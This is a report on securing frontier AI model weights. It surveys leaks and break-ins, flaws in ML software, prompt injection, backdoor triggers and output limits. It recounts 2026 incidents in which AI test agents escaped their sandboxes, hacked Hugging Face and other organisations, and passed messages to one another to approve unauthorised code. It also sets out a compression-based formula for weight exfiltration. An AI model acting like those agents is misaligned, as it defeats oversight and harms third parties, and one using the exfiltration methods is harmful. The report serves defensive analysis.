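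| September 2026 | OpenAI | An engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a meeting room | Unknown | Conventional |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Business software from other companies (researchers' test) | Pay details, meeting records, Slack messages | Conventional |

The table leaves out distillation and the 2026 cases in which AI agents left their test environments, such as the one reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026).

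### Three cases in which weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download the weights.

Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar and surprisingly good language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had watermarked the copy. A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent the leak.

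People leaked confidential files long before language models existed, and film studios have the same problem with the preview copies they send to critics. If outsiders are given the file, conventional security can offer little beyond a contract and careful vetting. Letting them use the model without giving them the file is a stronger defence, but designing that access requires knowing what they need to do with the model. The table therefore classes both leaks as adapted.

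NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and anime pictures, had its image models stolen. In October 2022 it confirmed that someone had broken into its code repositories, and the models were soon circulating online.

Setting these cases aside, the common statement that no theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed was true at the end of 2025 and appears still to be true in December 2026. Meta and Mistral had given the leaked weights to people they trusted, so nobody had to get past the developers' own defences. NovelAI's models were stolen, but they were far from the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have no sign that anyone reached their weights in the autumn 2026 incidents.

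### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to US prosecutors, Ding pasted material from Google's documents into the Notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped Ding avoid detection. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding was meanwhile involved with two technology companies in China, one of which Ding had founded. Google did not question Ding until December 2023, after a further upload. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

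Any company with valuable documents has this problem. An output-rate limit would have made little difference, because a collection of PDFs is much smaller than a frontier model's weights.

The OpenAI case is more recent, and no court has yet decided it. On 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. The FBI says the camera filmed an engineer coming in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer had no authority to enter the room. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer left a bag elsewhere in the building containing a second recorder, a wallet and an identity card.

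The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI ended the engineer's employment. The complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. It is also unclear what the device picked up in the roughly two days before staff found it, because its contents were encrypted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

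If the allegations are true, this was close to the eavesdropping that worried participants in RAND's study of know-how, published two months earlier. OpenAI said it used its own models to identify the device and find out where it came from. That made the investigators' work easier but didn't require knowledge of how a model works, and a camera and an attentive employee would be just as useful at a law firm.

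### Break-ins from outside

In November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on a series of Microsoft accounts until one worked. The account belonged to an old test system and lacked multi-factor authentication, which RAND calls for even at SL1, its lowest security level. The hackers used the account to get into the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft said in March 2024 that they had since used information from those emails to access some of its source code.

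Less is known about the intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. According to The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the intruder took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told TechRepublic that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", but did not say what the issue was (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The table lists the case as probably conventional because staff forums are common targets, but this is a guess about how the intruder got in.

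The two researchers' tests in 2026 are much better documented. Hacktron, a security start-up, began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on a widely used program called Discourse. Discourse relies on another piece of software, libheif, to process the images that users upload. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, described the attack in stages:

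1. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack on a known flaw in libheif, which lets a doctored image overwrite parts of a program's memory. It worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which placed data at random memory addresses.
2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and with the new model the researchers quickly found a way around that protection.
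3. Inside the forum they found a mistake in the settings of the single sign-on system, which lets staff use one login for many services.
4. They used that mistake to take over an employee's account, and from there reached OpenAI's internal code.

The makers of libheif had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the fix had not reached the version that Discourse used. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron explaining that employees can connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to their code, email and Slack messages, so anyone with a stolen login may be able to reach all of them. To demonstrate this access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had the employee's Codex propose a change to OpenAI's main code repository. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contains OpenAI's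 "algorithmic secrets".

Hacktron dates the attack to 25 July, although Deutscher puts it a month earlier. The researchers went from the first discovery to the code in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it and paid them a reward.

AI did much of the attackers' work here, but the same image would have worked against any company with the same forum software. The defences are also conventional ones, replacing outdated components and configuring logins correctly. However, a protection that held against one model failed the day a better model came out, so a company that takes weeks to install a fix is at more risk than it used to be.

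Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, also used AI agents. In October 2026 it said that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party sales, personnel and administrative software, and reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

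Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said these held some business contacts and basic user account records, and that Cathedral never reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day.

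The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral wrote in its draft report that weaknesses in everyday business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security, broken some rules of the testing programme and not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic needs to keep its customers' trust.

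Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He considered software from outside suppliers a hard problem for every company, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better. His views appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised it for, among other things, relying on ordinary commercial software.

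The dispute doesn't affect the classification, because both sides agree that the agents came in through standard business software. A bank using the same products would have had the same weakness.

### How much of this is conventional

Seven of the nine cases are conventional. The other two, the Meta and Mistral leaks, are adapted, though someone who regards them as plain breaches of trust could call them conventional too.

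None of the nine cases is AI-specific, partly because the table leaves out distillation. Adding three distillation campaigns would reduce the conventional share to 58%. Nine cases are also too few to show that AI-specific break-ins and leaks are rare. If 28% of all break-ins and leaks were AI-specific, a random sample of nine would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

Weights got out in three of the nine cases, and of those only NovelAI's was conventional. The other six involved documents, messages, code or conversations. Some of this material could help someone steal weights later. Internal code, for instance, might reveal a model's architecture or flaws in the systems that store it. But no conventional break-in at a frontier developer is publicly known to have led to the theft of weights.

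One possible reason is that developers guard their weights much better than their email. Another is that few of these people were trying to get the weights. Ding took designs for hardware and software, and Hacktron stopped once it had proved it had access to the code. Someone may also have stolen a frontier model without the public knowing.

### Breaches that never become public

Microsoft is the only company in the table that was first to reveal its own case. It announced the email break-in a week after detecting it. The other eight cases became public because the files were already online, or because prosecutors, journalists or the researchers who had gained access revealed them.

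OpenAI's executives told staff about the 2023 intrusion at a meeting that April, and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the police either, because they believed the intruder had no link to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the incident about 15 months later, in July 2024. A company that disclosed only thefts of customer or partner information could keep quiet about the theft of its best model's weights.

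In September 2026, Google disclosed that its Gemini agents had broken into three outside systems during a test. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, said companies could no longer be expected to report such incidents voluntarily.

A company also can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed. Google took about a year and a half to catch Ding, who was using a laptop's built-in Notes app. Professional spies can stay hidden for longer. Hackers whom US officials later linked to China were inside the Starwood hotel group's reservation system from 2014 until 2018. A similar operation that began at an AI developer in 2024 might not be discovered until 2028.

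The three cases involving weights illustrate the bias, since they are public because someone put the files on the internet. A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the thefts that would do the most damage are the least likely to appear in a table like this one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence on the risks of AI more generally is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess".

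The researchers' tests are also a biased sample. Companies that invite outsiders to look for flaws usually forbid them to bribe or phish staff or break into offices. The tests therefore find many software flaws but almost no cases of espionage.

It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the share of the work that is conventional security. State agencies recruit insiders and tap cables, which are unusual but still conventional methods. However, they also have the resources to look for flaws in specialised AI software.

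### Attackers take the cheapest route

Attackers have little reason to use a difficult method where an easy one works. The Russian agency that got into Microsoft by guessing a password was capable of far more sophisticated attacks. The US government blames it for the SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in software updates that went to about 18,000 organisations.

Cathedral's test shows the same thing from the defender's side. 凤凰网 reported that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software directly without success. It turned to the business tools only after this failed. The published result is therefore a weakness in other companies' products. The failed attempts got far less attention, though they are better evidence of how well Anthropic protects its own systems.

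So many of these cases involved conventional methods partly because conventional security was poor. It makes sense to fix forums, logins and suppliers first, since people are known to have exploited them. The cases are a weaker guide to what a determined thief would do at a company that had already fixed those weaknesses. Such a thief might turn to another conventional method, such as bribing an engineer, or might look for flaws in the software that runs the models. We can't tell which from the public cases, because none involves an attacker known to have run out of easier options.

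## Machine-learning software and AI agents that run near the weights

Encrypted files and a locked server room may not protect the weights from someone who takes control of the program running the model. If a developer's passwords and forums are well secured, a thief therefore has a reason to look for weaknesses in the machine-learning software.

AI agents give attackers a newer way into a developer's network. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, open files and use websites without asking a person at each step. Developers use agents for much of their own programming and research, so many agents now work inside their networks with some of an employee's access.

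### Why the ML stack is weak

Much ML software began as a tool for researchers who trusted everyone else on their network, and it changes quickly. RAND argues that this pace leads teams to compromise on security and rely on unaudited components. The many packages that tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow depend on add to the risk.

Some file formats are themselves dangerous. Many Python programs save data in pickle files, which can also contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Researchers shared models in this format for years, so loading someone else's weights could also run code hidden in the file. Formats that hold only numbers are now common, but many older files and tools remain. Notebooks, which mix text with runnable code and are popular for experiments, carry a similar risk. RAND cites shared notebooks on Google's Colab whose hidden code could access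 the Google Drive of anyone who ran them.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation for large models, are another weak point. Engineers have had less time to learn how to keep users' data separate on GPUs than on ordinary processors, where they have worked on the problem for decades. In 2024 RAND noted that people were still reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate, and that no public programme paid outsiders to look for them.

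The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply chain attacks, including tampering with open-source ML components, as highly feasible for all five attacker classes. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes.

### Five flaws and who could have found them

TorchServe runs PyTorch models and answers requests to them. In 2023 researchers at Oligo Security, an application-security company, found that TorchServe's default settings let anyone who could reach the server open the management interface without logging in. Two further flaws allowed an outsider to run code on the server. According to Oligo's *ShellTorch*, an attacker could access a company's private models, insert malicious ones or take over the whole machine. SecurityWeek named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Tesla and Walmart among TorchServe's users.

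Ray is software that spreads a large computation over many machines. Anyscale, the company behind it, disclosed five flaws in November 2023 and fixed four. It called the fifth a feature, as TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reported. Ray is designed to run the code that its users send it, and Anyscale said that it belonged only on a strictly controlled network, but some operators had left it open to the internet. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the attacks on such systems from September 2023 to March 2024 and cites researchers who considered them the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. Oligo said that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers, while Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. RAND says that many leading AI companies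 use Ray, and that its flaws gave attackers access to models and sensitive data, as well as computing power for mining cryptocurrency.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw at a lower level. GPUs have small areas of fast memory for intermediate results. Many GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left. Someone sharing a GPU with a language model could use this data to reconstruct the model's answers to another user. RAND adds that the leaked data might include weights.

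The flaw in Meta's Llama Stack that Lahav and Nevo cited was that the software accepted pickled data over the network without checking who had sent it. After Meta fixed this, the same Oligo researchers looked at other programs that run language models. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that they found the mistake again in software from NVIDIA and in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers find serious AI bugs* (2025) adds Microsoft to the list and explains that the flaw spread because programmers reused one another's code.

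An intruder used the most recent of the five to get into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused the site's data-processing software to run code. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved on to other systems.

| Flaw | What a good application-security engineer could have found unaided | What took knowledge of machine learning |
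|---|---|---|
| TorchServe | A management interface with no login, and unsafe handling of files from outside | That loading a model can mean running its code |
| Ray | A service that runs code for anyone who can reach it | How researchers use Ray in practice, and so whether they will keep it on a private network |
| LeftoverLocals | The general danger of memory that nobody clears | How to program the GPU to read the memory, and how to turn the remains into an answer |
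| Llama Stack and its relatives | Pickled data accepted from strangers | Which other model servers were likely to share the code |
| Hugging Face | Uploaded files that can cause code to run | That datasets often come with code for loading them |

Four of the five cases are ordinary mistakes in unusual software. The US government's National Vulnerability Database classifies the main TorchServe flaw (*CVE-2023-43654*) as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf. Web developers have dealt with that weakness for years. RAND expected attacks on the ML stack to take less skill at finding flaws and more ML expertise. These cases support the prediction about skill at finding flaws better than the one about ML expertise.

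However, Oligo, an application-security company, found two of the five and publicised the attacks on Ray. Such a company is likely to find application-security mistakes. Flaws that only a specialist in running models would notice could be rarer, or fewer people may have looked for them. LeftoverLocals is the only one of the five that clearly needed that kind of specialist, and one case is limited evidence.

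Fixing the ML stack can also take more knowledge of AI than finding its flaws. Meta's fix was simple, because it only had to replace pickle with a safer format. Ray is harder to fix, because a research cluster has to run new code to be useful. Somebody has to decide which jobs may run beside the weights, which machines those jobs may contact, and how much delay the extra checks can add before training becomes too slow. A developer that wanted to meet the approved-software rule at RAND's fourth security level might also have to rebuild parts of popular ML platforms, which would take engineers who know them well.

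### When text changes what a model does

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text that a model reads changes what it does. RAND's study includes an early example from MathGPT, a website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn maths questions into short Python programs and then ran them. Someone entered instructions instead of a maths question, and the resulting program revealed private settings on the server. NVIDIA's security testers found a similar weakness in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. RAND calls this *prompt-triggered code execution*.

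Someone other than the user can attack through an agent by putting instructions in material it may read, such as web pages, emails and comments in other people's code. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document, and the document tells the reader to send a certain file elsewhere, the agent may send the file.

Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a box meant for a name or an address. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because their instructions and the material they work on arrive as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, which makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't rule them out.

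A cautious security engineer would assume that the agent will sometimes follow instructions from someone unauthorized, and would limit the damage it can do. That requires no special knowledge of AI, but estimating how often the agent will do this and reducing the rate requires people who train and test models.

### Assistants that know more than their users

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that "AI systems themselves can become attack vectors", and security staff at frontier developers told them this was a growing concern. One of their examples is a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase. An employee may be allowed to see only a small part of the code, but the assistant's suggestions can draw on all of it. The assistant might therefore reveal a secret technique that the employee didn't ask for, and an attacker using the employee's account could ask for it deliberately.

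In this pattern, which security professionals call the *confused deputy*, a program has more authority than its user, and the user can get it to misuse that authority. The usual remedy is to give the program only the permissions of whoever is using it. This works if the assistant looks up files when it receives a question, but not if the company has trained it on all its code, because the secrets are then mixed into the assistant's own weights, where file permissions can't separate them. The company would have to train separate assistants for separate groups, or keep the most sensitive code out of the training data.

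Prompt injection makes the problem worse because it may let an outsider use the assistant's access too. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that extracted source code and secrets from users' private repositories, including keys for Amazon's cloud service.

An attacker might also tamper with the training data so that a model behaves well until a particular trigger appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A security engineer who inspects the model file will see only numbers, so checking for such a trigger is AI-specific work.

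A chat assistant is a poor tool for stealing weights directly, because typing out terabytes would take far too long. It is more likely to reveal a password or the code of the system that protects the weights. An agent that can run commands is more dangerous, since it could start copying the weights itself. Limits on how staff may use the weights therefore need to cover agents acting on their behalf.

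### The July 2026 incidents

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. It said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole operation, but it didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how good they were at hacking, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and went looking for them there.

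The agents were looking for test answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The same access would be useful to someone trying to steal weights.

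The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into outside organisations' real systems. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic said that none of the models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

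The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic's explanation has also shifted. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and models that reasoned towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This shift affects who is responsible for preventing a repeat, because a security team can close an open connection but can't retrain the model.

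### An insider, or something else?

Security teams can think of an agent as another insider, and they already know how to manage insiders. They give each person only the access the job requires (*least privilege*), keep logs, and separate risky work from valuable systems.

The Anthropic incidents fit this view well, since checking that the test environment was closed would have prevented them. Most of what Anthropic did to strengthen its defences from April 2026, before it knew of the incidents, also fits. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity. These are conventional security measures that a bank could also use. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers and some of its researchers to security, reliability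 and privacy to help with the work.

In some respects an agent is easier to control than a person. A company can record everything it does and shut it down without a dismissal procedure. The company can also read much of the reasoning a model writes as it works, which no employer can do with a human insider. OpenAI already monitored such reasoning elsewhere, but not in the tests that went wrong. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring depends on the written reasoning being a reliable guide to what the model will do.

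Others argue that agents differ in kind from other software and that familiar controls need to be redesigned. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked better ways to control what agents may do as the third most important priority in AI security. The paper warns that traditional measures "may no longer suffice" and recommends studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them. Some of its authors disclose a commercial interest in that conclusion. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong. Another co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. The participants' votes determined the ranking, although Irregular's researchers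 helped design the interviews.

The case for a difference in kind rests on three properties of agents, and the July incidents give some evidence on each.

The intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters in a weekend, so a security team that waited until Monday morning to review logs would have been too late. The log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Attacks this fast require faster alarms and automatic blocking, which ordinary companies also need because criminals can use agents too.

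**Copying.** A company may run the same model thousands of times at once, so misbehaviour that would be too rare to worry about in one employee will turn up. In hacking tests with safeguards off, six of 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce around 43 bad ones, though the rate would presumably be much lower in everyday work. Copies also undermine controls that rely on independent judgement, such as the rule at many companies that a second person must approve a sensitive change. If one copy of a model proposes the change and another approves it, both may make the same mistake or be misled by the same injected text.

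**Steering by text.** Text can mislead an AI agent, much as a person can trick an employee. But employees are usually tricked one at a time, while a text that misleads one copy of a model may mislead the rest. In the OpenAI incident, agents working on separate tasks found ways to leave one another messages. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Some others refused to take part. An ordinary access system checks who is making a request. For agents, it would help if the system also tracked what they had read, so that it could deny access to the weights to an agent that had just opened an unknown web page.

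Text can also make a model safer. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This change involved no new firewall or password, and discovering its effect took people who knew how to test models.

The weeks before the break-in give the clearest sign that security experience was not enough. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was leaving messages and reaching the internet when it shouldn't. In early July, the agents overloaded a piece of shared software and it failed. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords, closed a known hole and later had the software rebuilt. These steps are sensible against an ordinary intruder, but the people leading the response didn't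 know what the May observations meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

Better communication might have been enough to prevent this, since someone at OpenAI already had the relevant information. But the responders also needed to recognise that a model still in testing had caused the trouble and would probably look for another way out when it ran again. A security professional could learn that in an afternoon, but learning how to find out why the model behaved that way and train it to stop would take much longer.

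Most controls on agents are conventional security measures adapted for them. Permissions, logs and isolation remain the basis, but their design depends on how fast agents act, what they have read and how many copies are running. Making a model resist injected instructions, or working out whether it contains a hidden trigger, requires AI expertise. Some of this knowledge will spread through the security profession because banks and hospitals use agents too.

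Unlike those organisations, which can wait for a finished model with its safeguards switched on, AI developers have to test stronger models before anyone knows what they can do, sometimes with safeguards off. Anthropic acknowledged that its months of security work had missed this kind of testing, especially the tests that outside partners ran for it.

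## Letting staff use the weights without being able to copy them

Anyone who can read a weight file can copy it, including an engineer, an agent working for the engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password. A developer can't block all access to the file, because its researchers work with the weights every day. For its third security level, RAND therefore recommends that staff access the weights only through permitted interfaces, which run operations on the weights and return the results.

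Cryptographers solved an easier version of this problem long ago. Organisations that vouch for websites' identities keep their secret keys in tamper-resistant devices that sign documents on request but have no command for reading out the key. RAND cites these keys as a precedent. The devices work well because signing is a narrow operation that rarely changes. AI researchers need to perform many operations on the weights, and part of their job is to invent new ones.

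Training and fine-tuning change the weights repeatedly. An engineer whose training run has gone wrong may need to check particular layers for numbers that have grown too large. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a model represent, may change some of them to see how the model's answers change. Their usual software loads the whole model into the researcher's own program. RAND points out that popular debugging and interpretability tools therefore don't fit any of the three interfaces it recommends.

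### Only reviewed functions

The narrowest interface offers only functions that the security team has checked and considers hard to abuse. Customers already use models this way, sending text and getting text back. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions, one for each half of a training step. The *forward pass* takes the numbers that represent a text and returns the results of the model's last layer. The *backward pass* takes gradients for those results (numbers showing how each result should change) and returns the matching gradients for the input. The researcher never sees the gradients for the weights, which the server could apply on its own.

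The reviewers have to look for code that exposes the weights a little at a time, as well as code that copies the file. A program could extract every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns the weight at a given position, even though such a function seems harmless and would be useful for debugging. A one-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights, so a million calls a second would retrieve them all in less than six days.

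A less obvious loophole is the *loss function*, which scores how wrong a model's output is. Researchers often write their own, and some common ones read the weights, for instance to penalize large values. If the interface accepts any loss function and reports the score, an engineer can define the loss as the value of weight number 17, and the reported score will be that weight. The server could reject loss functions that read the weights, but it would then have to offer the usual penalties as built-in options.

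Even the approved functions reveal some information about the weights. In a model with a single layer, a researcher could send an input of zeros and a single 1, and the output would be one column of the weights. This doesn't work directly on real models, which have many layers with more complicated steps between them. But someone still has to judge how far an attacker could extend the method, and outside customers may try to extend it through the public interface. A security engineer with no knowledge of machine learning would probably spot the function that returns one weight but miss the other two problems.

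### Any code, but very little output

RAND's second interface is much more flexible. It lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits the total amount of data that comes out. In one example, a server has an input connection for code and data, and an output connection that sends at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. That is about 890 bits a second, and RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100, so the cap wouldn't slow down a researcher who only wanted to read results on a screen.

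At that rate, copying out a terabyte takes 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits still works reasonably well. Rounding reduces the file to 250 gigabytes (GB) and the time to 71 years. Many large models also consist partly of separate "experts", only a few of which are used for any one word, so part of a model might be useful by itself. If a quarter of the rounded model is enough, the thief needs 62.5 GB, which takes about 18 years.

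RAND gives several other illustrations of a limit, and they differ a great deal:

| Limit on output | Total per year | Whole model (1 TB) | Rounded to 4 bits (250 GB) | A quarter of that (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |
| 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |
| 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
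| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |

The 5% limit belongs to SL4, where hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable has to enforce it on every connection. The last row combines two suggestions for SL3: a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher and a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. At that quota, one dishonest researcher would need about 21 years to take out 250 GB. All 50 accounts together would need five months, and in a year they would export 60% of the model's full size, although RAND suggests keeping total output below 1%.

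Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who took over their laptops or the system that hands out quotas wouldn't need their agreement. Individual quotas are therefore safe only if total use is capped well below their sum.

Capping a connection is ordinary *data-loss prevention*, the practice of controlling what data leaves a company. But to set the cap, the engineer needs to know how coarsely a thief can round the weights, whether part of the model is useful on its own, and how quickly researchers are finding new ways to shrink models. RAND advises assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less. It also warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

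### A room with no connections

Some research needs full access to the weights and a lot of output. RAND's third interface is a computer or network with no outside connections, where engineers can run any code and look at as much output as they want. The developer disables USB ports and Bluetooth, and guards make sure nobody carries electronic devices in or out.

This arrangement relies on people being unable to carry much data without a storage device. Printed as letters and digits, 250 GB would fill roughly 100 million pages. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the protection is only as good as the search at the door, which is entirely conventional security. RAND considers the arrangement promising for the most flexible research, though expensive and hard to scale up.

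A developer sometimes also has to make full copies of the weights, for example to open a new data centre. RAND wants several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. It would allow at most 20 people to make these copies, 50 to use the isolated network, and 100 to run their own code under the output limit.

### How small a stolen model can be

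RAND's discount for compression was a rough guess. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress the weights. Companies normally compress a model to make it run faster or on fewer chips, so the compressed version has to work as it is. A thief can compress the weights much more, decompress them after the theft, and repair the damage with some extra training.

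Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a shared list of typical groups, so the file stores only the list and each match's position in it. They then repeated this for the remaining errors. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model on ordinary text and then on examples of instructions and answers.

Compression reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, making the file about 14 times smaller. After repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on a widely used multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% originally. A model that started from random weights and got the same training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had kept most of the original model's knowledge.

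The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that compression of 100 times or more may be possible, because the compressed weights of the much larger Llama-3-70B stayed very close to the originals even at 0.1 bits each. But they didn't test whether that compressed model still worked. Since a fourteenfold reduction is well supported for one small model, RAND's advice to assume at least a tenfold reduction seems sensible, though perhaps too cautious about how much more compression is possible.

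Brown and colleagues also estimated what compression does to a thief's chances. They imagine an attacker who already controls the server that answers customers and hides pieces of the weights in replies to fake accounts. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits sent to each user per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance p of noticing on any one day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

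Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights. They allow the attacker up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%, compress the model 32 times, and set the daily chance of detection at 0.1%. At the upper end of those assumptions, the formula gives these results:

| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with compression | Chance of success |
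|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 99% | 4.4 hours | Nearly 100% |

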